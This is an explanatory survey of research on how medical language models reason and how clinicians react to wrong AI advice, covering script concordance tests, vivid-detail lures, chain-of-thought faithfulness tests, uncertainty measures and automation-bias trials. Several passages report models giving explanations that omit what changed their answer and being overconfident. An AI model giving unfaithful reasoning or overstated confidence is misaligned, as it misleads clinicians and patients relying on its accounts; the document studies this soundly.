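The tests described so far have one right answer, but much of a doctor's work is adjusting a suspicion as new facts come in. Medical schools assess this skill with script concordance tests. The student reads a short case and a possible diagnosis or plan, then learns a new fact and rates how it changes the likelihood, usually on a scale from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely).

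A panel of experts answers the same questions, and the student's mark depends on how many of them agree. Under the usual rule, if $n_k$ experts chose rating $k$, that rating earns

$$\text{credit}(k) = \frac{n_k}{\max_j n_j}$$

Suppose the suspected diagnosis is low blood sugar in the man who uses insulin, and the new fact is that he ate a full lunch an hour ago. Of ten experts, six choose −1, three choose 0 and one chooses −2. A student who chooses −1 gets full credit, and one who chooses 0 gets half. A student who chooses −2 sees the right direction but overreacts, and gets a sixth.

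Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues gathered 750 of these questions from ten sets. Nine of the sets were previously unreleased, according to *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an early version of the study, so the models are unlikely to have memorised their answers. The researchers compared the models' responses with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians.

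The final version appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025 and covered ten models. According to the PcMED Project's summary, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. o1-preview scored 58.2%, DeepSeek-R1 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. The better models matched or beat students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. o1-preview did outscore physicians on Brodeur and colleagues' management vignettes, which presented all the facts at once.

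The models consistently erred toward extremes, choosing the ends of the scale too often and seldom choosing zero. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that they treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time. They tried to justify such details instead of dismissing them, according to ICT&health's *Study* (2025). A doctor who gives a chatbot each new result as it arrives should expect its diagnosis to shift more than the evidence warrants.

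PcMED Project suggests that training models to reason step by step may make them less flexible under uncertainty. The scores don't clearly support this, because o3, a reasoning model, scored highest, while other reasoning models scored below GPT-4o. It is unclear why o3 did better than the rest.

The scoring favours doctors to some extent, because the answer key consists of other doctors' opinions. A model would lose marks for disagreeing with a panel even where the panel was wrong. It could also gain marks by never answering −2 or +2, without reasoning any better. The models' reaction to irrelevant facts is harder to dismiss as a matter of opinion, because they treated details as significant that the experts thought were not.

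### One vivid detail

A 22-year-old man has had fever, cough and muscle aches for five days. The most probable diagnosis is a viral infection of the airways. In a second version of the case, he also came back from Nigeria about a week ago. Nadkarni and Omar's *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI* reports a randomised study of 100 cases like this, each with and without one vivid detail. The detail brings to mind a "lure" diagnosis, here malaria, which the researchers judged less probable than the ordinary one. Both versions had the same four answer options.

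The researchers, at Mount Sinai in New York, tested 22 models in June 2026. For comparison, 47 clinicians, including eight medical students, each answered 24 questions drawn from 21 of the cases. Everyone had to choose the single most probable diagnosis. The table shows results for those 21 cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro is in both groups of models.

| | Chose the lure, no detail | Chose the lure, with detail | Correct, no detail | Correct, with detail |
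|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.0% | 27.8% | 86.3% | 54.6% |
| 20 core models | 1.6% | 88.7% | 89.7% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.1% | 59.4% | 99.1% | 39.0% |

The three frontier models were almost perfect without the detail but did worse than the clinicians when it was included. GPT-5.5 was the least affected of all the models, but it still chose the lure 53.6% of the time.

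The malaria example raises a serious problem with the answer key. A doctor who sees a fever in someone just back from Nigeria should test for malaria that day, because a delay can kill. "Malaria" might be a poor estimate of probability but still lead to the safer action. The researchers cite the clinicians' 86.3% accuracy in support of their key, but that figure comes from the cases without the detail. When the detail was included, 54.6% of the clinicians' answers matched the key. The clinicians don't seem to have been motivated by safety, though. They chose the lure 157 times after reading the detail, and gave ruling out a serious disease as the reason only twice.

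The size of the effect also depends on the choice of cases. Across all 100 cases, the three frontier models chose the lure 22.6% of the time without the detail and 50.7% with it. On the 79 cases outside the shared set, the rates were about 29% and 48%, a rise of about 20 points, compared with 59 points on the 21 shared cases. The models' accuracy on those 79 cases was only about 56% even without the detail. Either the cases were harder or their answer key was less reliable, and it is unclear which because no clinicians answered them.

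The clinician data are interim. US participants chose the lure 40.7% of the time, compared with 13.2% for Israeli participants. The clinicians typically answered in about ten seconds, so the study compares the models with quick judgements.

Instructions changed the models' answers a great deal. One prompt told them to prioritise common causes and to treat details such as travel as non-decisive unless they materially changed the probability. With this prompt, Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy on all 100 cases with the vivid detail present rose from 46.2% to 75.0%, the same as its accuracy without the detail. The model could weigh the detail as the researchers wanted, but did so only when told to. The prompt also revealed what the test was checking, and if a hospital adopted it, the model might be less likely to raise malaria in a traveller with a fever. When another prompt told the models to avoid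 missing rare or serious diseases, Opus 4.8's accuracy on the same cases fell to 30.8%.

A doctor in this situation would want two answers, the most likely diagnosis and the dangerous one to rule out. Asking for each one separately avoids making the model choose between them.

### What a chain of thought shows

Many chatbots display a reasoning model's chain of thought, or a summary of it. If this text showed how the model reached its answer, a doctor could read it instead of testing the model with altered cases.

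Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if the answer depended on the reasons in the chain. A chain of thought can be medically sound and still unfaithful. The answer also depends on the question, so a familiar phrase in the question can determine the answer regardless of the reasoning steps.

Researchers can test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful by inserting a hint. They ask a question, then ask it again with an added remark such as "a senior colleague suspects sepsis", where sepsis is wrong. When the answer changes to sepsis, they check whether the chain of thought mentions the colleague. If the hint changed 40 answers and the chain of thought mentioned it in 10 of them, the other 30 would have omitted something that changed the answer.

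In the other common test, researchers alter a step in a finished chain of reasoning, such as changing "glucose 2.1" to "glucose 7.8", and have the model continue from there. If it still concludes that the patient has low blood sugar, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. But the model may have used the correct reading in the question to override the altered one, so researchers need to read the continuation before calling the chain unfaithful.

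The vivid details in the Mount Sinai study worked much like hints. Nadkarni and Omar searched 500 of the models' outputs per condition for certain words. With ordinary instructions, 59.4% of the explanations mentioned the detail when it was present. The detail often changed the diagnosis, but the published figures don't show how many of the explanations that omitted it accompanied a changed answer, so they don't give a rate of unfaithfulness.

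The researchers had also switched off the models' reasoning modes, so those explanations were not chains of thought. If a model explains its choice only after giving it, the explanation can't have influenced the choice, because each token depends only on the text before it. The same is true when someone asks a chatbot "why?" after it has answered.

Chen and colleagues examined GPT-5's reasoning on the altered cases it got wrong and found that in over 35% of these errors, the reasoning never mentioned the decisive findings. They classed 43% as too little analysis of findings that the reasoning did mention, and 22% as explaining the findings away in favour of the usual diagnosis. (The paper describes the last two as shares of the remaining errors, but the three figures add up to 100%, so they are probably shares of all errors.) Reasoning that left out the decisive findings may well have reflected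 how the model reached its diagnosis, since the omission fits a diagnosis that ignored them. It would also have helped a doctor, who could have looked for the decisive finding and noticed that it was missing.

A model's written reasoning can also reveal a false assumption. In the amputated-limb question, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, like o1's answer, included the claim that blood pressure can be measured with a cuff on the forehead. Any nurse who read that reasoning would reject the advice.

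Length may be another warning sign. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) describes a clinical analysis of DeepSeek-R1 in which answers under 5,000 characters were much more likely to be correct. Longer ones often reflected uncertainty or justified a wrong conclusion after the fact. Hard questions tend to produce both long chains of reasoning and errors, so shortening the chain wouldn't necessarily improve the answer. A doctor could still treat an unusually long chain as a reason to check the answer.

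Much of the medical research on reasoning chains instead examines whether they look right to experts. *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, for example, compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with that of medical experts. Close agreement would make the text more useful to read, but it wouldn't show that the answer depended on it. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) found a gap between how good the models' reasoning looked and how often their diagnoses were right. It warns that plausible but wrong chains may increase users' trust in wrong answers.

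A false step or a missing finding in a model's chain of reasoning is therefore a good reason to doubt its conclusion, but a chain that seems sound adds little assurance beyond the answer itself.

### Expert pattern recognition and newer models

Doctors also diagnose by pattern. A dermatologist can recognise shingles at a glance, without reasoning through every other rash. Pattern completion is a fault only when it continues after a fact has contradicted the pattern, and people make that mistake too. The physicians got a third of the mARC-QA questions wrong, and a single detail lowered the accuracy of clinicians in the Mount Sinai study by 32 points. The models' scores mean little without a human comparison. The models did worse than experienced clinicians on mARC-QA, the script concordance questions and the 21 shared Mount Sinai cases, although the mARC-QA comparison rests on five people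 and the Mount Sinai data are interim.

These tests also reveal little about typical cases, where the familiar answer is usually right. A doctor has more reason for caution when she can name the fact that makes her patient unusual. She can then ask the question again in a new conversation, leaving that fact out. If the answer should change but doesn't, the model probably didn't use the fact.

Newer models seem to be improving. The frontier models in the Mount Sinai study chose the lure much less often than the core group, even with their reasoning modes off. Reasoning might reduce the effect further, since the reasoning models lost the fewest marks on Bedi and colleagues' altered questions and o1-mini resisted the biased patients described earlier. But the script concordance scores are a reason not to assume that reasoning always helps.

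*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* tested models that had to gather the information about a case themselves. Newer models tended to perform better (a correlation of 0.51), but none scored above 68%. The paper interprets this limit as a barrier that larger models alone are unlikely to overcome. That conclusion seems premature. The correlation means that release date accounts for about a quarter of the variation in performance between models, and later models could still score above 68%.

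Newer models are difficult to retest on the mARC-QA questions because Kim and colleagues published them online, where developers may since have collected them as training data. A 2026 model that correctly answers the question about the missing brain may have reasoned to the answer or learned it from training. McCoy's team released its questions in a secure format, which should keep them useful for longer. Without that protection, researchers need to write new altered cases for each generation of models.

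## Estimating the uncertainty of a single answer

Altering the facts of a case tests how a model behaves in general, but a doctor with one answer needs to know whether to rely on it. Signals include the model's stated confidence, the probabilities it computes as it writes, and how closely its answer matches answers from further runs or other models.

| Signal | What goes in | What comes out | Access needed |
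|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | One answer and the probability of each token in it | A score from 0 to 1 | The model's weights, or an interface that returns probabilities |
| Agreement across samples | Answers to the same question, asked many times | The share that match the most common answer | Ordinary access |
| Semantic entropy | The same repeated answers, grouped by meaning | 0 if all agree, and more as they spread out | Ordinary access and a way to group the answers |
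| Agreement between models | Answers from several models | The share of models that agree | Access to each model |
| Conformal prediction | Scores for the possible answers, and a collection of questions with known answers | A set of answers that includes the right one at a chosen rate | A developer's tools and the collection of questions |

### Token probabilities

When a model answers a multiple-choice question with one letter, the probability of that letter can serve as a confidence score. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared this score with stated confidence in nine models from 2024, on US licensing exam questions. The token probability was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, although the Brier scores given earlier were similar for the two measures. The researchers also found the cut-off that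 best separated right from wrong answers for each model. The table shows five of the nine models.

| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Correct above the token cut-off | Correct below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 94% | 57% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 82% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 | 73% | 45% |

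The published rates imply that a doctor who double-checked only the GPT-4o answers below the token-probability cut-off would recheck about 28% of them and catch 87% of the errors. With the best cut-off for stated confidence, she would recheck about 38% and catch 74%. The researchers set the cut-offs on the same questions they used for testing, so both would probably do slightly worse on new questions. Token probability ranks answers well, but a doctor can't read it as the chance that an answer is correct, because GPT-4o's cut-off rounds to 100% and even an answer with a token probability of 98% belongs in the doubtful group.

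A written diagnosis has several tokens, so software has to combine their probabilities. One way is to average them. If $x$ is the question and $y_1$ to $y_L$ are the tokens of the answer, then

$$\text{average token probability} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_1,\dots,y_{l-1},\,x)$$

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how averaging token probabilities fails. A model wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", which it writes as five tokens. The first token, "Ant", had a low probability, but the rest were highly predictable once it was in place, so the average was 0.754. Multiplying the probabilities would preserve the effect of the low first one, but it gives longer answers lower scores. An answer of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, scores only 0.36.

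Next-word probability also depends on wording. If a model is equally likely to write "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", each phrase gets about half the probability, although the diagnosis is the same. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes next-word probability from pre-test probability, a doctor's estimate of how likely a disease is before a test. In reasoning models, once a chain of thought ends with "so this is pneumonia", the word "pneumonia" in the final answer will have a probability near 1, even if the chain could easily have reached a different diagnosis.

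### Agreement across repeated samples

A model can give different answers to the same question because it chooses partly at random among likely tokens. If the most common answer appears in $n_{\max}$ of $n$ runs, the agreement score is $n_{\max}/n$.

*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) builds on an earlier comparison that used open-ended cases and ran each question 15 times. In that comparison, agreement across runs was the best signal of uncertainty overall, ahead of token probabilities and stated confidence. It worked better for diagnosis than for treatment in three of the four models. For GPT-4, the best agreement measure had an AUROC of 0.79 on diagnosis and 0.71 on treatment. Llama 3 was the exception, with 0.68 on diagnosis and 0.75 on treatment. Treatment may be harder because several plans can be acceptable for one patient, so two answers can differ without either being wrong.

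Han, Shin and colleagues, in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (June 2026), tested newer models on 94 multiple-choice imaging cases with 20 runs each. They also combined agreement with stated confidence. If option $a$ appears $n_a$ times in $n$ runs, with an average stated confidence of $\bar{c}_a$, its score is

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{n_a\,\bar{c}_a}{n}$$

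An option that appears 12 times in 20 at an average confidence of 80% scores 48, and one that appears 8 times at 90% scores 36, so the first option becomes the answer. The table shows the AUROC of each signal.

| Model | Stated confidence, first run | Agreement | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.532 | 0.790 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.767 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.706 | 0.668 | 0.676 |
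| GPT-4o | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.629 |

Han and colleagues conclude that the combined score is more reliable than either signal alone. The evidence for this is strong with Gemini 3 Pro, whose stated confidence was almost useless. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a single stated confidence figure did slightly better than 20 runs. With only 94 cases, most differences within a row are small enough to be due to chance.

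Agreement between repeated answers can also greatly overstate accuracy. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* used 20 runs per question to measure the confidence of eight open-weight models on medical images. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 19 to 34 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 95% confidence and 65% accuracy. Kim and colleagues found the same problem on their questions with a misleading cue, which can produce the same wrong answer every time. On these questions, o1, Gemini and two DeepSeek models were overconfident by this measure despite their low accuracy.

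A developer can shrink the gap by recalibrating. In Platt scaling, software fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to questions with known answers, and then converts each raw confidence $c$ into

$$c' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(ac+b)}}$$

On open-ended image questions, this conversion cut the average calibration error of stated confidence in the mid-sized models from 0.419 to 0.042. It left the AUROC unchanged because it preserves the order of the scores, so a wrong answer that ranked above a right one still does. To change the ranking, the researchers added a measure of whether the answer depended on the image, obtained by altering the image and comparing the outputs. This raised the AUROC by 5.3 points on average.

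### Semantic entropy

Agreement is easy to count when the answers are letters, but "PE", "pulmonary embolism" and "a clot in the lung" look like three different answers to software that compares text. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. A language model typically does the grouping by checking whether each answer implies the other. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, then

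$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

The unit is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms. Suppose a doctor asks ten times what explains a patient's sudden breathlessness, and seven answers mean a lung clot, two mean pneumonia and one means heart failure. Then

$$H = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 \approx 0.80 \text{ nats}$$

Ten answers with ten different meanings would have an entropy of $\ln 10$, or about 2.30 nats. If all ten mean a lung clot, they form one group with $p = 1$, and the entropy is 0 because $\ln 1 = 0$.

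Now suppose the patient has a torn aorta and all ten answers still mean a lung clot. The entropy is again 0, because the formula doesn't take into account which answer is right. Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024) that the method won't catch consistent mistakes, and that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic. His team designed it to detect confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that are also arbitrary and so tend to change from run to run. This category is narrower than hallucination. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) points out that "hallucination" has come to include almost every kind of error.

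Consistent errors are likely in medicine because some diseases are much more common than others. Ren and colleagues describe a patient whose only symptom is a fever, which could mean flu, a cold or pneumonia. A model that has seen far more text about flu may answer "flu" every time. The entropy would then be low, even though a fever alone doesn't support a firm diagnosis.

Errors in grouping the answers can also distort the estimate. "Pneumonia" doesn't imply "bacterial pneumonia", so strict software puts them in separate groups and overstates the uncertainty. Software with a looser standard might group a 5 mg dose with a 50 mg dose of the same drug and hide a dangerous disagreement.

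*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends using semantic entropy as a safety gate to hold back answers that vary too much. This would be useful, but the answers that pass still need checking.

### Differences between specialties

Testoni and Calixto tested ten open-weight models on 1,810 exam questions from 11 specialties. Of the uncertainty scores they tested, semantic entropy from ten runs performed best overall, while measures based on token probabilities did poorly. Token probabilities probably did so much worse here than on the single-letter answers above because the models wrote out their answers.

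No model's uncertainty scores were reliable across all specialties and question types. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, a version of Llama 3 further trained on medical text, was the most accurate model on questions about procedures, at 71.5%, but its semantic entropy on those questions had the worst calibration and discrimination of the models compared. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B answered about 89% of questions correctly and Llama-3.1-70B about 85%, but Llama-3.1-70B was better calibrated. A hospital that validates an uncertainty score on cardiology questions should therefore test it again before paediatricians use it.

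The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, had the best discrimination overall, even though it got only about half of the obstetrics questions right. A weak model's errors may vary more across runs than a strong model's. If so, agreement between runs would become less useful as models improve. Whether this happens is still an open question, since Han and colleagues found the opposite pattern with Gemini 3 Pro, which was both the most accurate model and the one whose agreement best separated right answers from wrong ones.

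Running a model ten times is slow and expensive, so Testoni and Calixto also looked for signs of uncertainty in a single chain of thought. They counted the tokens, self-posed questions and uses of the word "Wait" in it. They then fitted a formula to 40% of the questions and used it to predict which answers to the other 60% were right. For DeepSeek-R1-70B, the formula's AUROC was 0.793, compared with 0.837 for semantic entropy and 0.661 for average token probability. For the other reasoning model, the figures were 0.769, 0.861 and 0.735. The result fits the earlier finding that answers with unusually long chains of thought are more often wrong, though two models are weak evidence for a general rule.

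### Confidence while the facts are still arriving

Ren and colleagues tested 27 signals on incomplete cases. They turned 583 cases into doctor–patient dialogues or written reports and revealed the information in six stages, from 1% to 100%. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 gave a diagnosis at each stage. Sixteen of the signals need a model's internal values, so the researchers could compute only the other 11 for GPT-4.1.

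No existing signal did well on every set of cases. Entropy computed from Llama 3.1's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.766 on exam cases but 0.501, no better than chance, on a set of synthetic patients. Stated confidence followed accuracy most steadily as facts were added, and for GPT-4.1 the correlation was at least 0.98 on all three sets of cases. But each correlation rests on six points, one per stage, so any score that rises steadily with more information would correlate well with accuracy. On the two sets of dialogues, GPT-4.1's stated confidence separated right diagnoses from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.68 and 0.63.

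The researchers then built their own method, MedConf, which bases confidence on the evidence for a diagnosis. In their example, a patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model suggests appendicitis. Software retrieves medical texts on appendicitis, and the model turns them into a list of expected findings, ranked by importance. The model then marks whether the patient's account supports each finding, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. Several decisive findings are missing from this patient's account, so the confidence is only 30 out of 100.

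On every set of cases, MedConf had a higher AUROC (0.67 to 0.80) than the best existing signal. In simulated consultations, a model kept questioning the patient until its confidence passed a threshold.

| Signal used to decide when to stop | Average length of consultation, in utterances | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 5.2 | 24% |
| Agreement across samples | 18.0 | 30% |
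| Stated confidence | 25.0 | 36% |
| MedConf | 17.8 | 36% |

The same team designed the benchmark and the method, and 36% is too low for any of these systems to diagnose patients alone. The idea is still useful because a doctor can apply it by hand. She can ask which findings a diagnosis should produce and compare them with the chart. This would also show her which findings nobody has checked for.

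### Sets of answers with a coverage rate

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of a score. A developer chooses a coverage rate, such as 90%, and collects questions with known answers. In a simple version, the model answers each of these questions many times. If the right answer makes up a share $f$ of the responses, the question gets the score $1 - f$, which is high when the model rarely gives the right answer. With 99 questions, the cut-off $q$ is the 90th smallest score. For a new question $x$, the set contains every answer $y$ that is common enough:

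$$C(x) = \{\,y : 1 - f(y) \leq q\,\}$$

If $q$ is 0.85, an answer must make up at least 15% of the responses to be included in the set. Suppose that, of 20 responses about a breathless patient, 12 give pneumonia, six give a lung clot and two give heart failure. The shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, so the set contains only pneumonia and a lung clot.

As long as new questions come from the same mix as the old ones, the set will include the right answer at least 90% of the time on average. Coverage can still vary widely between questions. If 80% of the questions are easy and the sets cover 97.5% of those, coverage on the hard ones could be 60% and overall coverage would still be 90%. The guarantee also no longer holds if a hospital's patients differ from the cases the developer used.

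Testoni and Calixto aimed for 90% coverage with three models and 20 runs per question. DeepSeek-R1-70B reached 93.8% with an average of 1.18 answers per set, and Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B reached 90.1% with 1.40, though its coverage fell to 86.2% on infectious diseases. Llama-3.1-70B reached only 85.5%, and its sets averaged 1.08 answers, so nearly all of them contained a single option. One possible reason for the low coverage is that a set built from sampled answers can't include a diagnosis the model never generated.

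A set of two or three diagnoses resembles a short differential, but the method selects them by probability, without regard to how dangerous each one is. In the example above, the set would omit a torn aorta that appeared in 5% of the runs, even though a doctor would want to rule it out before giving a blood thinner.

### Agreement between different models

A doctor may feel reassured when a second chatbot gives the same answer as the first. How much it should reassure her depends on whether the two tend to be wrong on the same questions. Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient needs a scan, and two models that are each wrong with probability $e$. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, then

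$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e^2 + \rho\,e(1-e)$$

The table uses models that are each right 80% of the time.

| Correlation of errors | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Accuracy when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 4% | 32% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 12% | 16% | 86% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 80% |

If the models' errors are independent, agreement between them raises the chance that the answer is right from 80% to 94%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, agreement adds only six percentage points, and at a correlation of 1 it adds nothing. As the correlation rises, the models also agree more often, even though their agreement gives less reason to trust the answer.

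Different models are likely to make some of the same errors because developers train them on much of the same web text, textbooks and papers. An outdated recommendation that many pages repeat can end up in all of them. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B is built on Llama 3, so its agreement with a Llama model adds little independent evidence, and two products with different names may run on the same model. A false detail or leading phrase in the doctor's question can also mislead every model she asks. In the Mount Sinai study, one vivid detail usually led the models to agree on a diagnosis that the researchers counted as wrong.

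A clinician learns more when chatbots disagree than when they agree. On disputed topics such as small thyroid nodules, different models can give opposite advice, and each rarely changes its advice. Asking a second chatbot may therefore be the only way to notice the dispute. In one trial, described in a later section, physicians saw a signal built from three models.

### What a clinician can get from current products

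A clinician using an ordinary chatbot can ask for a confidence percentage, repeat the question in a new conversation, or try another product. She can then group the answers by meaning, as in semantic entropy, but without calculating a score.

Getting the same answer from a model a few times in a row is only weak evidence that the answer is stable. If a model's answers to a question split 70%, 20% and 10% in the long run, three runs will all match about 35% of the time ($0.7^3 + 0.2^3 + 0.1^3 = 0.352$). If even one run gives a different answer, the answer is unstable and needs checking.

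A clinician usually can't get token probabilities, because chat windows don't normally display them and even developers can get them only if the company's programming interface supplies them. The exam study of token probabilities left out Claude and Gemini because their interfaces didn't supply them in 2024. Automated semantic entropy, recalibration and conformal prediction also require a developer or a hospital's technical staff. Recalibration and conformal prediction need a collection of cases with known answers as well, preferably from the hospital's own specialties.

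All of these signals measure only what an answer contains. A developer can split a treatment plan into its claims and score each one separately. But if all ten samples recommend the right ACE inhibitor and none mentions checking potassium, they agree perfectly and the score doesn't reflect the omission.

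## What wrong AI advice does to clinicians' diagnoses

A wrong answer harms a patient only if somebody acts on it. Suppose a model attributes a patient's chest pain to a lung clot when the cause is a torn aorta. A doctor who has noticed that the pulse differs between the two arms will probably reject the answer, but an undecided doctor may order a blood thinner. Researchers study this by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice and comparing their diagnoses with those made after correct advice or none. The wrong advice usually makes the diagnoses worse, often by a lot. It is less certain how often this happens in ordinary practice, or whether doctors accept a machine's mistakes more readily than a colleague's.

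### How a wrong suggestion takes hold

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides errors from automation bias into commission errors, where clinicians follow wrong advice despite contrary information, and omission errors, where they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. Several mechanisms could produce these errors, but few have been tested directly with LLMs.

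*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay too close to a first suggestion. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" before she looks at the chest X-ray may attribute a shadow to pneumonia that she would otherwise have attributed to heart failure. To test this with an LLM, researchers would show the same wrong advice to some doctors before they commit to a diagnosis and to others after. The trials of wrong LLM advice described below didn't vary the timing, so their results are consistent with anchoring but don't establish it.

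Readers may also take fluency as a sign of truth. This is reasonable with human authors, because people who don't know a disease well tend to write about it vaguely, but a language model is just as fluent when it is wrong. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* calls the problem a "fluency trap". The explanation is plausible, but testing it would require comparing a polished wrong answer with the same answer in clumsy prose, which the trials below didn't do.

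*Saving effort* is the most ordinary of the mechanisms. According to Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, a doctor can quickly confirm that a cited paper exists and contains the claim. Judging whether the model has overlooked the paper's exclusions takes much longer, and to check the final recommendation she may have to redo the whole argument. The review of automation bias in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. If that also holds for LLMs, doctors will rely on them most where errors are hardest to find.

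The last mechanism is *missing what the AI doesn't mention*. The best evidence comes from a mammography experiment that tracked radiologists' eyes as they read images with AI prompts. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, the radiologists looked at the case less and for a shorter time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39%. Because the experiment measured attention itself, it supports its mechanism more directly than the other evidence does. There seems to be no comparable experiment on written advice, even though Wu and colleagues found that omissions made up most of the severe errors in LLMs' plans.

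### The earlier evidence from imaging

Radiologists worked with automated suggestions long before chatbots existed. The best-known experiment on wrong suggestions is Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps determine what happens to the patient next. For each image, they saw a rating supposedly suggested by an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

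| Experience | Radiologists | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in practice, did better than the others but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. There were only five of them, so the exact figure is uncertain. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) also shows that reading times fell as the session went on, which could mean growing trust in the system or practice with it.

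Nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. If some of the 12 images were hard to rate, the radiologists would have made mistakes on them anyway. The radiologists did far better with right suggestions than with wrong ones, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that difference arose because wrong suggestions misled them and how much because right ones helped.

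In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely each of three conditions was to be the cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used.

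| Advice shown | Change from the 73.0% accuracy without AI, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

Clinicians therefore did worse with the biased model than with no AI, and the loss was about four times as large as the gain from the standard model. The heat maps should have exposed the problem, because some highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. But the heat maps reduced the harm by only 2.3 points, which chance could easily explain. Jabbour commented that a clinician has to understand what the explanation means, and a coloured patch on an X-ray gives little information.

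These imaging systems gave a category or a probability, whereas an LLM gives reasons in prose. Those reasons could help a doctor catch an error, because the doctor may know that one of them is false, or they could make the wrong conclusion more convincing.

### Physicians trained to use ChatGPT

The main trial with an LLM is Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, April 2026). The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with conventional resources.

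Half the physicians were randomly assigned to a control group and received recommendations without errors. The other 22 received recommendations with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group each answer came from then graded every answer on its list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

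| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The averages in the table cover all six cases, so they understate the fall in accuracy on the three with errors. If the physicians who received flawed advice did as well as the control group on the other three, their first choice was right in about 62% of the flawed cases (2 × 76.1 − 90.5 = 61.7), a fall of about 29 points. About 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the errors affected only those who consulted it, the fall among them was about 41 points (28.8 / 0.7).

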